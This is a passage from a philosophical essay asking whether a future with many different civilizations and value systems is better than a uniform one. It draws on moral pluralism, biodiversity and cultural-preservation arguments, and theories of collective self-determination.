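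People can also realize a value without aiming at it. Many utilitarians distinguish what makes an action right from how people should decide what to do, because someone who constantly tries to maximize happiness may produce less of it. A hundred civilizations devoted to faith, craft or honor might therefore be happier than a hundred devoted to happiness. This benefit would be purely instrumental, and Forethought doubts that it would be enough. People who care about something only as a means will usually produce less of it than people who want it for its own sake. For example, someone who loves owning books will end up with far more of them than someone who only wants to be well-read.

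Finally, a monist can count variety as part of the one value. Moore believed in a single property of goodness, yet his theory of organic unities allows this. But, as with Livermore's theory, a hedonist who valued varied pleasures could still want all hundred civilizations to accept hedonism.

### Beliefs can be false, but can a calling?

A value system contains beliefs about what is good or right, but it also contains loves, callings and ideals, which do not conflict in the way beliefs do. Two parents who each love their own child above all others are not contradicting each other. A woman who feels called to be a surgeon need not think her sister made a mistake by becoming a nun.

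The same is true of civilizations. Suppose each of the hundred has a different ideal, and its people say, "This is the best life for everyone." At most one of them is right. If they say instead, "This is the life we have chosen to live," all hundred may be right. The monist's comparison with wrong answers applies only to the first claim.

Strawson went further and described the region of ideals as one where truths can be "incompatible with each other". By truths he meant profound general statements about human life that capture people's imagination. For example, one person may live by the thought that we are nothing without one another, and another by the thought that each of us is finally alone. These could hardly both be literally true, so it makes more sense to read them as pointing to different things that deserve attention. According to a discussion of his paper in the Gifford Lectures,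 Strawson thought that reasoning could discover moral truth only about the rules a society needs, not about ideals.

Ideals are hard to separate from beliefs in practice because they often depend on them. The nun's calling makes sense to her because she believes God exists. If she is wrong, she has based her life on a mistake, although her patience and kindness may be just as admirable. An ideal can also be wasteful without being false. A hedonist could accept that a civilization of poets believes nothing untrue and still regret that its resources did not go to something more pleasant.

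### What if no values are correct?

Moral diversity is also one of the best-known reasons for doubting that there is a correct set of values. Sinhababu quotes the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who argued in 1977 that moral codes vary because they reflect different ways of life. Mackie thought this explained the variation better than the idea that people perceive objective values, most of them very badly. If there are no objective values, premise 1 of the monist's argument is false, and the hundred civilizations are not mistaken, because no set of values is correct.

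But this doesn't show that their variety is good. If there are no objective values, "diversity is good" isn't objectively true either, and whether someone wants a galaxy full of different civilizations or full of copies is a matter of preference.

Some antirealists can still speak of error in a weaker sense. They think what is good for a person to pursue is what that person would want after learning the facts and thinking carefully. A society that burns witches to stop a plague is mistaken by its own standards, because burning witches doesn't stop plagues. On this view, outsiders can criticize many value systems, but not one whose followers would still endorse cruelty after any amount of reflection.

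Dworkin thought that people can't step outside morality as easily as this suggests. In his Carnegie Council talk, he imagined three people arguing about abortion. One thinks it is always wrong, another thinks it is sometimes a duty, and the third thinks it raises no moral issue and is the woman's decision. A fourth tells them that there are no moral truths. Dworkin held that the fourth speaker has also taken a moral position, since it follows that nobody has a duty not to have an abortion. An antirealist could answer that, without moral truths, nothing is morally permitted either. But Dworkin's point works against the common argument that no value system is correct and we therefore ought to leave other civilizations alone, because that "ought" is itself a moral claim.

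### Would reflection bring civilizations to agree?

If there are correct values, civilizations might eventually find them. Forethought quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggests that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best track over time, much as a planet's gravity captures objects that come close enough. Many moral disputes depend on disputes about facts, such as whether legal euthanasia would lead to abuse. People with better evidence, and with advice from AI systems that reason better than any human philosopher, would make fewer factual mistakes.

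Some philosophers expect agreement even without objective values. *Should we expect moral convergence?*, an unsigned set of draft notes, cites Michael Smith, who thinks we can have some confidence that fully rational people would come to want the same things. The notes also mention David Sobel, who thinks value depends on what people would want under ideal conditions but doubts they would all want the same things.

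Forethought is more pessimistic about convergence. Humanity has done little moral reflection so far, and people whose views are close now may end up far apart after much more of it, just as people who walk in different directions from the same place are still close after ten meters but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Present trends are also poor evidence of convergence. Forethought mentions surveys suggesting that societies become more secular and individualistic as they grow richer, but Jackson and Medvedev found that countries had moved apart on most of the values they studied. Even if values were converging, that might only show which values suit an industrial economy.

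Forethought also argues that agreement is unlikely whether or not there are objective values. If there are, the truth about them may be so alien that people would not act on it, and some may avoid learning it because they don't want to change. If there are none, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have no obvious reason to reach the same conclusions. Two classical utilitarians could agree that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which experiences and kinds of mind contain the most of it.

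These arguments are persuasive against expecting the precise agreement needed to hit a narrow target, but weaker against expecting rough agreement. Civilizations could settle many factual disputes and come to condemn slavery without agreeing about the ideal experience. Evidence and argument probably won't settle the choice between a life of contemplation and a life of adventure, since neither choice has to rest on a mistake.

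### Would free agreement be a loss?

Agreement can come from pressure as well as reasons. In 1890, after the United States government had pressed the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against it. Forethought reports that most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Civilizations might likewise converge on whatever values help a society grow rich or win wars. But suppose all hundred civilizations came to agree only because they had considered the same evidence and found the same arguments convincing.

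According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams argue that it can be rational to regret even a correct choice, because the better option may lack something the other had. This seems to favor pluralism, since it is hard to see why anyone would regret getting more of the same. Thomas Hurka replies that monists can feel regret too. If we give ten units of pleasure to one person when we could have given five to another, the second person gets nothing, and we can be sorry about that. The *Encyclopedia* objects that this isn't a moral loss for a monist, who counts only the total. A monist could therefore miss the ninety-nine abandoned value systems but, if the total had gone up, could not think the world was morally worse without them.

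A pluralist doesn't have to regret every agreement. Dante built his *Paradiso* on the belief that the Sun goes around the Earth, but nobody needs to mourn that belief, because we can enjoy the poem without sharing it. A way of life is harder to keep than a poem once people stop believing in it. If the hundred civilizations gave up a false belief that some people are born to serve others, they would lose nothing worth having. But if they all took up contemplation and nobody felt called to exploration or theater any longer, something good would disappear even though no one had made a mistake.

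## Do the arguments for saving species and cultures apply to future civilizations?

People already try to prevent some losses even when nobody has made a mistake. When a frog species goes extinct or the last speaker of a language dies, many of us think the world has lost something, even if nobody needed the frog and the speaker's grandchildren are doing well. Our reasons for thinking so might also support wanting many different civilizations in the far future, but most of these reasons only support keeping what already exists.

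### What governments have agreed

In the preamble to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, governments declare themselves "conscious of the intrinsic value of biological diversity". Baum and Owe note that every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the convention. The preamble also lists nine other kinds of value, from genetic to recreational, without arguing for any of them. It calls development and ending poverty the "first and overriding priorities" of developing countries, so the governments that accepted the intrinsic value of biodiversity did not expect it to outweigh much.

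The first article of UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity* (2001) extends the idea to human societies, stating that "cultural diversity is as necessary for humankind as biodiversity is for nature". The declaration counts value systems as part of culture, so it covers diversity of values. But it defends cultural diversity as a source of exchange, innovation and creativity, which makes diversity valuable only as a means.

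The comparison with nature is also a weaker argument for preserving cultures than it sounds. Morrow explains that ecologists have largely given up the idea that ecosystems are fragile and need every species. Many species fill the same role as others, and an ecosystem that loses important species may change into a different one rather than collapse, as when a prairie becomes a forest. By the same reasoning, humankind might be able to do without many of its cultures.

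The fourth article prohibits using cultural diversity to justify violating human rights. A treaty protecting species doesn't need this clause, because plants and animals can't violate anyone's rights.

### Does the value lie in the variety or in each species?

In *Philosophical Problems for Environmentalism* (1986), the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the value of diversity can't explain why environmentalists care so much about single extinctions. If there were ten million species and one beetle died out, someone who cared only about diversity would hardly mind, yet many environmentalists mind a great deal. Baum and Owe find this reasonable but reply that it shows only that these people value something besides diversity, perhaps the species themselves.

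Sober's point matters more in some futures than in others. If a million civilizations fill the galaxy, losing one barely reduces their variety, but if there are only three, losing one might remove a third of the value systems in existence. The loss would also be greater if the civilization had no close relatives, a factor that the economist Martin Weitzman included in his method for ranking species for conservation.

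Sober thought the best reason to save species was aesthetic. Heyd (2010), in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, sets out the parallel between species and works of art: both are unique, rarity makes both more valuable, we want to see both in their original setting, and neither has value without people to appreciate it. Heyd agrees with the last point and compares natural diversity to the treasures of the Louvre, which would be worthless in a world without people. This reason is easier to apply to a civilization than to a species of frog, because a civilization contains people who can appreciate it.

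Sober was less impressed by the argument that a species might turn out to be useful, which he called the argument from ignorance. Attfield (2011), in *Sober, Environmentalists, Species, and Ignorance*, replies that it is an argument from probability. A small chance that a plant contains a cure for cancer can justify protecting plant species, even if nobody knows which one has it. Attfield's reply is a good defense of variety as a means, but it doesn't show that variety is good for its own sake.

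The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston holds in *Our duties to endangered species* that each species has value of its own, even if it has no use. His earlier article *Duties to endangered species* (1985) describes a species as a form of life that each organism inherits, embodies and passes on. On this view, causing an extinction is wrong because it stops that form of life from being passed on. Shooting two sparrows out of a million ends two lives, but shooting the last breeding pair also ends a line that is millions of years old.

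A civilization is a lineage too, although people pass it on through language, upbringing and institutions instead of genes. If Rolston's view extends to civilizations, destroying the only civilization of contemplatives would be a wrong beyond the harm to its members. If one civilization in the copied future ended, the same form of life would continue in the other ninety-nine.

One difficulty with the view is explaining how a species can have a moral claim of its own. In *On the Moral Considerability of Homo sapiens and Other Species*, Sandler and Crane find several problems with an attempt to show that humanity has a good distinct from that of individual people, and they expect similar attempts for other species to face many of the same ones. The members of a civilization suffer if it collapses, but it is hard to say who suffers if they all contentedly take up another way of life.

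The other difficulty is deciding what counts as one species. In 1978, the United States Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to save a small fish called the snail darter. *Duties to Endangered Species* quotes the court's finding that Congress meant endangered species to have "the highest of priorities". In 2025, a team led by the Yale biologist Thomas Near argued that the snail darter was never a separate species, but an eastern population of another fish. If so, the dam would not have ended a species.

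Cultures have even less definite boundaries. Alan Patten, a political theorist at Princeton, describes a growing number of critics who complain that defenders of multiculturalism treat cultures as bounded units with fixed content. In *Rethinking Culture* (2011), he proposes that people share a culture when the same distinct set of institutions and practices has shaped them, even if they now disagree about what to believe. This is close to Rolston's picture of a lineage. But it means a culture can survive while its values change completely, so preserving a culture doesn't guarantee preserving its values.

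### When in doubt, should we preserve?

Morrow notes that Lori Gruen has called for abandoning the idea of intrinsic value in nature, and that Markku Oksanen and Patrik Baard think it doesn't apply to biodiversity. She suggests that much of this disagreement arises because people use the term in different senses, and she defends only the weak, non-instrumental sense.

Morrow argues, in part, that we should presume biodiversity has intrinsic value unless someone shows otherwise. Many people sincerely value the variety of life for its own sake, and there is nothing cruel or perverse about doing so. Ignoring them would be a serious moral error if they are right, whereas listening to them if they are wrong might waste money and effort without being morally wrong.

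This argument works much less well for civilizations. Protecting a worthless moss wastes some land and money, but protecting a civilization built on slavery is a grave moral error because it helps to keep people enslaved. Caution therefore gives reasons both for and against preserving a civilization, and the presumption in favor holds only if we already have reason to think the civilization treats people decently.

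Other critics argue that diversity can be bad. Baum and Owe report Bouville's observation that more sick people would make a mostly healthy population more diverse. Sarkar makes the same point about poverty in a rich population. Baum and Owe answer that these are differences in the *amount* of a good thing, while people who value biodiversity care about differences in *kind*. This distinction is useful for civilizations, since one that prizes contemplation differs in kind from one that prizes adventure. But if one civilization protects all its children and another protects half of them, they differ in amount, and nobody should want that difference for the sake of variety.

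### The assimilation machine

Neil Levy asks what is bad about the loss of a culture when it harms nobody. In a thought experiment that Baum and Owe describe, a machine painlessly turns willing members of a disadvantaged minority into members of the majority. Inuit people, for example, might become Western, English-speaking liberals. They may well be better off, since they gain the majority's advantages. Once everyone in the minority has gone through the machine, their former culture no longer exists.

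Levy expects us to feel that this is a loss, and Baum and Owe do. Levy then applies Sober's argument. In a world with thousands of cultures, losing one reduces diversity only slightly, so diversity can't fully explain why the loss seems so bad.

One rival explanation is guilt. Governments in Canada and Australia took indigenous children from their families to make them more like the majority, and it is hard to imagine a willing Inuit volunteer without thinking of that history. Heyd argues that guilt about past suppression, rather than an abstract ideal of diversity, usually motivates policies that support threatened cultures. He sees the same pattern in conservation, where people make special efforts for the eagles, pandas and buffalo that humans nearly wiped out. To remove the influence of guilt, suppose instead that the people of Iceland, who are rich and under no pressure, all choose to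 use the machine. Many of us would still feel that something valuable had been lost, so guilt is probably not the whole explanation. Guilt also gives us no reason to create a new civilization, because one that doesn't exist yet has suffered no injustice.

Another explanation is respect for what earlier generations made. Icelanders spent a thousand years building a literature and a way of life, and many of them hoped their descendants would continue it. Heyd accepts that respect for past effort can help to justify cultural diversity, but he doubts that people's interest in their own culture extends to having their children keep it. Jewish immigrants to the United States from eastern Europe needed newspapers in Yiddish. Their children grew up reading English and had no interest in Yiddish papers, so ordinary upbringing had much the same effect as Levy's machine, only more slowly. Heyd thinks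 it is unclear that the papers' survival would have been in the children's interest.

### Can anyone guarantee that a culture survives?

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought a government could properly try to keep a culture alive. In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992), he discusses Quebec, where the law prevented French speakers and immigrants from sending their children to English-language schools. Taylor explains that Quebec wanted to make sure future generations would include people who wished to use French. Bilingual services would be enough if the aim were only to let today's French speakers use their language. He thought a liberal society could adopt Quebec's goal if it protected basic rights, such as freedom of speech and religion.

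Taylor also suggested we should presume that everyone can learn something important from any culture that has sustained a whole society for a long time, though close study may prove this wrong. Since the presumption depends on a long record, it doesn't support a way of life that nobody has tried.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *Struggles for Recognition in the Democratic Constitutional State* (1993) that we can't preserve cultures the way conservationists preserve species. A tradition, unlike a species, survives only if the people who grow up in it become convinced that it is worth continuing. A state can give them the chance to be convinced, but guaranteeing the result would take away their freedom to say no. Habermas thought that a tradition also needs this freedom to stay alive, because members renew a tradition by responding to its critics and to those who leave.

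A defender of Quebec's efforts to protect French could answer that no child chooses a first language. An English school produces English speakers just as surely as a French school produces French speakers, so a government that refuses to protect French isn't leaving the choice to children. This is a fair argument for supporting a culture, but it doesn't justify guaranteeing the culture's survival, because adults who grew up speaking French can still decide to raise their children in English.

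Anyone who planned a galaxy of a hundred civilizations and wanted the variety to last would face the same problem. Each civilization's members would have to remain free to reject its ideal, and after a few centuries some would. The planner could prevent this only by controlling what people learned or where they could go. The result would resemble a zoo, and Heyd remarks that zoos and tribal reservations are evidence that actual diversity has declined. Habermas's argument shows that nobody can promise to preserve a *living* variety of values, whether or not peoples have a right to make such choices for themselves.

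### Keeping what we have

In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have a reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when we could replace it with something more valuable. For example, a museum might be able to obtain a slightly better painting by destroying one it already has. Cohen thought that someone who would always make such exchanges cares about how much value exists but not about the things that have it.

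Suppose a civilization of poets has a value of 100, and someone could painlessly dissolve it and replace it with one worth 105. A person who wants as much value as possible should do it. Cohen would refuse, though he allowed that a large enough gain could justify a replacement. He did not extend his conservatism to injustice, so he would not consider a caste system's age a reason to keep it.

Cohen's view explains some common attitudes better than the value of diversity does. Heyd cites an estimate that 99.9 percent of all species that ever lived are extinct, and asks why we worry about the panda if we don't regret the loss of the dinosaurs. For Cohen, the difference is that the panda still exists and can be saved. His view also avoids a problem for theories on which each further copy of a civilization adds less value, which imply that we have less reason to keep the hundredth copy than to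 keep a unique civilization. For Cohen, the hundredth copy is also a particular valuable thing, so we have a reason to keep it too.

But this means Cohen's argument is about keeping what already exists, not about variety. If only one civilization existed and someone proposed to replace it with a hundred different and slightly better ones, he would have a reason to object. And if we are starting from nothing, the argument doesn't help us choose between the varied future and the copied one.

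### Reasons to preserve and reasons to create

Few conservationists believe that breeding a new species of frog would be as good as saving an equally distinct old one, as it would be if variety were what mattered about species. Ronald Dworkin described the attitude behind their reluctance in *Life's Dominion* (1993). We want more of some things, such as knowledge, however much we already have, but we value other things only once they exist. Dworkin did not wish that Tintoretto had painted more pictures, but he would have been appalled if someone had destroyed an existing one. He thought most of us feel the same way about species, and that few people would consider it important to engineer new kinds of bird.

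Dworkin explained this by treating each species as an achievement of evolution, which it would be a shame to waste. Heyd objects that an achievement requires someone trying to achieve something, and evolution has no goals. He adds that nobody feels this shame about bacteria or rats. His first objection doesn't apply to cultures, which people made, often with great effort. Dworkin's explanation therefore works better for civilizations than for species, but it covers only civilizations that somebody has already built.

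Joachim Boldt considered the creation of new forms of life because biotechnology may make it possible. According to Baum and Owe, he gives two reasons for valuing biodiversity. The first, awe at the variety of life, is a reason to protect existing life but not to create more. The second, kinship among living things, could be a reason to protect existing life or to create more. Baum and Owe conclude that neither reason shows that diversity in general is intrinsically valuable, since awe requires an observer and many diverse things have no kinship with one another.

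Even if kinship is a reason to found new civilizations, it gives no reason to make them different. All civilizations descended from people on Earth would be related, and copies of one civilization would be at least as closely related as a hundred different ones. McShane's worry about a world too varied to hold together could be a reason not to keep inventing new kinds of civilization, but it would not justify destroying any that already exist.

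The table compares how the main considerations apply in each case.

| Consideration | Species | Existing civilizations | Civilizations that do not yet exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreplaceability | Extinction is usually permanent | Records preserve only part of a way of life | There is nothing yet to lose |
| Shared history | Each has a long evolutionary past that nobody planned | Generations built it, often hoping to pass it on | None at the start, though it grows with time |
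| Awe | Strong for what is ancient and wild | Respect for human effort fits better | The founders could admire only their own plan |
| Members' consent | Not needed | Essential, since a culture lives only if its members continue it | Founders can consent, but their children can't |
| Capacity to do wrong | None | It can oppress its members or attack others, so its survival may be bad | Nobody knows in advance, though founders can set limits |

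### Civilizations that exist and civilizations that might

If a civilization already exists, treats people decently and has members who want to continue it, we have a reason to help it survive. Most of that reason comes from its history and what its people have put into it, so the reason would be nearly as strong if a very similar civilization existed nearby. Outsiders can help by removing pressures such as conquest, poverty or a ban on a language. If its members are content to gradually abandon it, outsiders are entitled to do little more than keep good records, even if they are right to feel sad.

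These arguments provide almost no reason to create civilizations that don't exist. Someone deciding whether to settle a hundred star systems with one way of life or with a hundred has to rely on the arguments about variety itself. The value of preserving a civilization once it exists doesn't give us a reason to found as many kinds as possible, just as the duty to keep promises doesn't give us a reason to make as many promises as possible.

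Future civilizations will probably descend from present ones, so the real choice is more complicated than a comparison between two imaginary futures. If founding identical colonies everywhere required settlers to give up Yoruba, Japanese and Navajo traditions, it would destroy existing cultures, and the arguments for preservation would count against it. Those arguments would favor letting people carry their traditions to new worlds, where distance would in time produce civilizations that nobody had planned.

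## Should we protect diversity, or the right of peoples to choose?

Letting settlers carry their traditions to new worlds would respect their wishes and probably keep the future varied. But the two aims can conflict. Someone who values diversity wants a world with many value systems, while someone who believes in *collective self-determination* thinks each people has a claim to run its own affairs, which others must respect whether or not the result is varied.

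A people with the right to decide what becomes of its culture may decide to give it up, so protecting that right may not preserve diversity. The two aims are easy to confuse because, as Patten notes in *Cultural Success*, citing the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, being attached to something generally involves wanting it to flourish. It is therefore natural to think that rights to a culture must exist to promote its success.

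### Two drugs and a machine

In *The Moral Standing of States*, Walzer (1980) imagines a country called Algeria where revolutionaries promised a secular democracy but created a repressive religious regime with deep roots in the country's history. The Swedish government has a chemical that, if added to Algeria's water supply, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats who felt no sense of loss. Walzer assumes social democracy is far better than the regime, but he is certain the Swedes should not use the chemical.

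People who value diversity and people who believe in self-determination can both agree with him, since the chemical would make the world more uniform and would override what Algerians care about. Suppose instead that the Algerians are becoming social democrats on their own, and that the Swedes, who would miss the old Algeria, have a second chemical that would stop the change. Diversity is a reason to use it, but self-determination rules it out as firmly as it rules out the first. If the Algerians wanted to use Neil Levy's assimilation machine, diversity would be a reason to stop them, but self-determination would be a reason to let them.

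Someone can hold both values by treating self-determination as a limit on how we may pursue diversity. They would refuse to drug the Algerians but would still be sorry that the old culture was gone.

A distinctive regime that oppresses its own people is harder to judge. Its fall might make the world less varied, but few people think variety justifies the oppression. Whether self-determination protects the regime depends on whether the rulers' choices count or their people's.

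### Why should a people govern itself?

In *National Self-Determination*, Margalit and Raz (1990) base the claim on the well-being of individuals. They focus on *encompassing groups*, such as nations, tribes and some religious communities, whose cultures cover many areas of life, from careers to marriage to cooking, and shape the people who grow up in them. Members recognize one another as members, even though there are too many of them to know each other personally. Belonging is an important part of how they see themselves, and it doesn't depend on achievement. Novel readers do not usually form an encompassing group, because they don't share a way of life and can read novels whether or not anyone recognizes them as readers.

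Margalit and Raz think that people live well by succeeding in worthwhile goals and relationships, and that they get most of their goals from their culture. If others persecute a group or its culture decays, its members have fewer and worse options. If others despise the group, its members may lose self-respect. Self-government is valuable when a group needs it to prevent these harms. Some argue that self-government is also good in itself, because people need to express their membership in the group through politics. Margalit and Raz reply that people can do so in a state that several nations share.

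The right to self-determination settles who decides, not which decision is best, so a group's choice of independence is binding even if it is a mistake. Margalit and Raz would prefer an impartial international court to decide, but they think nobody could rely on such a court's judgments being enforced. They also attach conditions to the right:

- The group must be a substantial majority in the territory, and an overwhelming majority must have a lasting wish for independence.
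- The group must be seeking prosperity and self-respect. Katanga, a province that broke away from the Congo in 1960, could not claim the right in order to keep its uranium mines for itself.
- The new state must be likely to respect its inhabitants' basic rights, and it must take steps to avoid seriously harming other countries.

None of this requires a group to differ from others. If a hundred civilizations were identical, the members of each would still need their own civilization to flourish. Margalit and Raz also hold that, other things equal, the fortunes of a larger group matter more because they affect more people. Someone who valued diversity might give more weight to a small and unusual people than to a large one that resembled its neighbors.

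### Must outsiders put up with tyranny?

Walzer appeals to people's right to live as members of a historic community and to work out its politics among themselves. Beitz, in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*, identifies collective self-determination as the central value in Walzer's position. Walzer thinks citizens may be entitled to overthrow a government that foreigners have no right to attack. Foreigners know too little about a country's history and loyalties to judge it, so they must presume that its government fits its community in some way. The presumption fails when a subject nation is in active revolt, or when a government massacres, enslaves or expels large numbers of people. Foreigners may also intervene in a civil war to counter another country's intervention.

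In 1978, the Sandinista rebels in Nicaragua lost their first campaign against the Somoza dictatorship. They won the following year after building a broader coalition, which required them to commit to a particular kind of government. Walzer argues that if a foreign army had rescued them in 1978, it would have cut short the bargaining that built this coalition, and the intervening country would have shaped the new government with whichever rebels it favored.

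This is a good reason for foreign armies to stay out, but it does not show that an oppressive regime belongs to its people. Walzer admits that it may seem paradoxical for Algerians to have a right to a state that violates their rights. He would give the same answer if Algeria had a feminist movement, because foreigners can't judge the movement's strength until it has won enough support to change Algerian politics on its own. But a woman the regime has silenced can hardly take part in the political process Walzer wants to protect.

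In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls argues that liberal societies should accept some non-liberal societies, which he calls *decent* peoples, as equals and not just refrain from attacking them. A decent people is peaceful, and its laws protect basic human rights, such as freedom from slavery. Its government need not be democratic, but it must consult the groups its members belong to and answer their objections. His imaginary example is Kazanistan, a country where only Muslims can hold the highest offices but people of other religions can worship without fear, and where dissent has led to important reforms in the rights of women.

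Rawls believes that some cultures are good in themselves, but he doesn't rely on this belief when he argues for toleration. He argues that it is good for people to be attached to their own culture and take part in its public life, and that denying respect to decent peoples would make them bitter. He adds that a decent people may be more likely to adopt liberal institutions if liberal peoples treat it with respect. His toleration therefore isn't meant to preserve variety, and if it worked as he hopes, there would be fewer kinds of political society.

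Kok-Chor Tan (2005), in *International Toleration*, objects that Rawls lets down dissenters in decent societies. A woman who wanted to challenge women's subordinate position might have to speak through male heads of households or religious leaders, whose authority is part of what she is challenging. Tan also thinks Rawls's comparison with toleration within a liberal state fails. Such a state tolerates religions that are not liberal, but it does not let their followers replace liberal politics with a religious hierarchy. Tan separates judging a society from intervening in it. He thinks liberal societies should be free to criticize Kazanistan and support its dissenters, but he does not want anyone to invade it.

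Maffettone, in *Toleration, decency and self-determination in The Law of Peoples*, defends Rawls by arguing that a state can use its power to limit differences without being oppressive. According to Audard, critics on the other side, such as John Gray, think Rawls is too ready to apply a liberal model to the whole world. Tan's point about dissenters is strong, because a people's self-respect is a poor reason to leave some of its members without a proper voice. But recognizing Kazanistan might help its dissenters more than shunning it would, and we can't settle that by philosophical argument.

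### Does a person need one culture or many?

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka starts from individual freedom. People can't choose freely without options, and they learn from their culture what the options are and why they might matter. Lecture notes for the University of Regina's *Sociology 304* quote his description of culture as a "context of choice", from *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). Kymlicka means a *societal culture*, which covers the full range of public and private life and usually belongs to a nation.

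Kymlicka distinguishes the existence of a culture from its character. During the Quiet Revolution of the 1960s, French speakers in Quebec gave up much of their Catholic way of life. They still had a French-speaking society with its own schools, newspapers and politics, and so a context in which to choose. Kymlicka would help minorities protect themselves from a majority's decisions, but he would not usually let them keep a tradition going by restricting their own members' freedom.

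Jeremy Waldron, in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992), replies that people need cultural materials but don't need them all to come from one culture. His cosmopolitan might live in San Francisco, eat Chinese food, listen to Verdi and practice Buddhist meditation. Waldron also warns that real communities "do not come ready-packaged", and that loyalty to them can rest on old hatreds as much as on old traditions. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* adds that people can fully evaluate their values only if they can compare them with those of other cultures. Kymlicka answers Waldron that the San Franciscan still lives within American culture, which has absorbed these things and made them available in English.

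Neither view implies that diversity is good for its own sake. Everyone in the copied future could have a secure culture, so Kymlicka's argument gives no reason to object to the copied future. Waldron's cosmopolitans would miss the variety, but only as a source of options and comparisons. They also depend on other people to maintain that variety. If everyone sampled many traditions and nobody devoted their life to one, there might eventually be fewer to sample.

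### Is the right to leave enough?

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would let groups keep almost any rules they like, provided that members are free to leave. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he compares a free society to a group of islands in a sea of mutual toleration, each a community with its own authority. He bases this view on freedom of conscience, because he thinks nobody should force people to live in ways they believe are wrong. Robert Nozick's framework for utopia, in which people form and leave communities as they wish, has a similar structure. Kukathas does not aim at variety, so in his view nobody would be wronged if everyone freely moved to the same island.

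A right to leave is worth little to someone who can't afford to use it. A Hutterite farming colony in Manitoba expelled several members who had joined another church. When they asked for a share of the colony's property, Canada's Supreme Court ruled in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) that they were not entitled to any. There are obstacles besides money. Margalit and Raz observe that giving up one culture for another is slow, painful and rarely complete. Someone who wanted to leave a civilization around a distant star would also need a ship, and the journey might take decades.

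Young children can't leave, and their upbringing shapes what they will want later. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after eighth grade. Most Amish children join the church as adults, perhaps because they like the life, or perhaps because their upbringing has prepared them for no other. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that girls are often the least able to leave, because many traditional groups give them less education and expect them to marry early.

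Artificial intelligence could make it much easier to isolate a community. Today, parents who want to shield their children from outside influences have to check every book and website, accept inferior substitutes, and risk leaving their children unable to find good jobs. AI systems could write thousands of absorbing novels that fit the parents' beliefs, teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and monitor every message a child receives. If nobody needed to work for a living, an isolated upbringing would do children little economic harm. If people also stopped dying of old age, the founders could run the community for centuries, and a church school in the year 3000 might still teach that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

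AI could also make it riskier to leave a community open. Companies could use it to make entertainment that is very hard to stop watching, and swindlers could use it to study people and work out how to win each one's trust. Parents would then have good reason to fear the outside world. A teenager who lost her faith because an AI system manipulated her would not have chosen freely, and neither would one who kept her faith because she had never heard an argument against it. Better advice might not persuade insular groups to open up, because many people would reject an adviser before giving up a belief central to their lives.

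To have a real choice, children need honest information about other ways of life and skills they could use elsewhere. Someone has to ensure they get both even if their community objects, which would require more outside interference than Kukathas wants. They also need somewhere to go. Rawls thinks decent peoples must allow and assist emigration, but he compares the right to emigrate to the right to marry, which also requires someone else's agreement. A woman who escapes a patriarchal civilization gains nothing by moving to an identical one. The right to leave is therefore a reason to want at least a few different societies, but only as a means to a real choice.

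### When governments defend diversity

In March 2023, Chinese president Xi Jinping announced the Global Civilization Initiative, calling on countries to respect the diversity of civilizations and not to impose their own values or models on others. That October, according to Baltic Worlds' *A Multipolar World?*, Vladimir Putin described a coming world of "civilization-states" such as Russia, China and India. He said it would be based on equality and diversity, and would replace a universalism that the West had tried to impose by force.

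Walzer and Rawls would agree that powerful countries should not force their values on others. But the Chinese and Russian governments have suppressed differences among the people they rule. In 2022, the United Nations human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. A 2018 Russian law made lessons in minority languages such as Tatar voluntary, even in republics where those languages are official. Putin has also written that Russians and Ukrainians are one people, so his idea of a world of civilization-states may not allow for a Ukraine that wants to be separate.

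Jose Ramos, who welcomes the end of American dominance, draws on the Indian thinker Ashis Nandy to explain how talk of civilizations can lead to uniformity. A civilization contains many traditions, some of which contradict each other. States take stories and images from it to build a single national identity, and demand complete loyalty to that identity. Ramos argues that civilizations can't have a real dialogue until they acknowledge their internal variety.

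*Cultural Dissent* describes modern societies as becoming more alike across cultures and more varied within them. Jackson and Medvedev's survey results cast doubt on the first claim, but if the second is right, a government that wants its country to have one distinctive character will increasingly have to oppose its own citizens.

A state that suppresses its minorities may still add to the variety among states, so it can defend itself by appealing to diversity between civilizations. It can't so easily appeal to self-determination, because it would be claiming a right it denies to the peoples under its rule.

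### What self-determination can justify

Self-determination can protect a people's way of life even if that way of life has no special value. A hedonist might think that ninety-nine of a hundred civilizations were wrong about what matters, and still accept that they had a right to make their own mistakes. The hedonist could argue with them but would have no right to conquer them or change their minds with a drug. Someone who admired their differences would also have no right to stop them from changing.

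But we can respect a people's choices only if that people exists. Margalit and Raz point out that the right of self-determination belongs to a territory's inhabitants, so it does not apply to an uninhabited island. They add that different principles might apply in a world with vast areas of unoccupied fertile land, which is roughly what the first settlers of other star systems might find. We can use self-determination to decide how to treat civilizations once they exist, but not how many to found or whether to make them different. If the inhabitants of the varied future and the copied future had all chosen their ways of life freely, self-determination would give us no reason to prefer either future.

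Uniformity would give us a reason to check whether the choices in the copied future were really free. Tan thinks that when nobody in a society openly dissents, we should suspect that its rulers have indoctrinated people. Similarly, if a hundred peoples had governed themselves for thousands of years and all still lived in exactly the same way, we should ask whether someone had prevented them from choosing anything else.

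## How could diversity among value systems be measured?

Suppose two civilizations, A and B, have nearly the same values, while a third, C, has very different ones. If one is about to disappear, anyone who values variety will hope it isn't C. To say how much worse losing C would be, or to weigh that loss against people's happiness, they need a measure of diversity. Counting civilizations isn't enough, because a count ignores how different they are and how evenly people are spread among them, both of which Stirling considers necessary to diversity. Economists and mathematicians have devised better measures, mostly for species, and we can try applying them to civilizations.

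### Adding up distances

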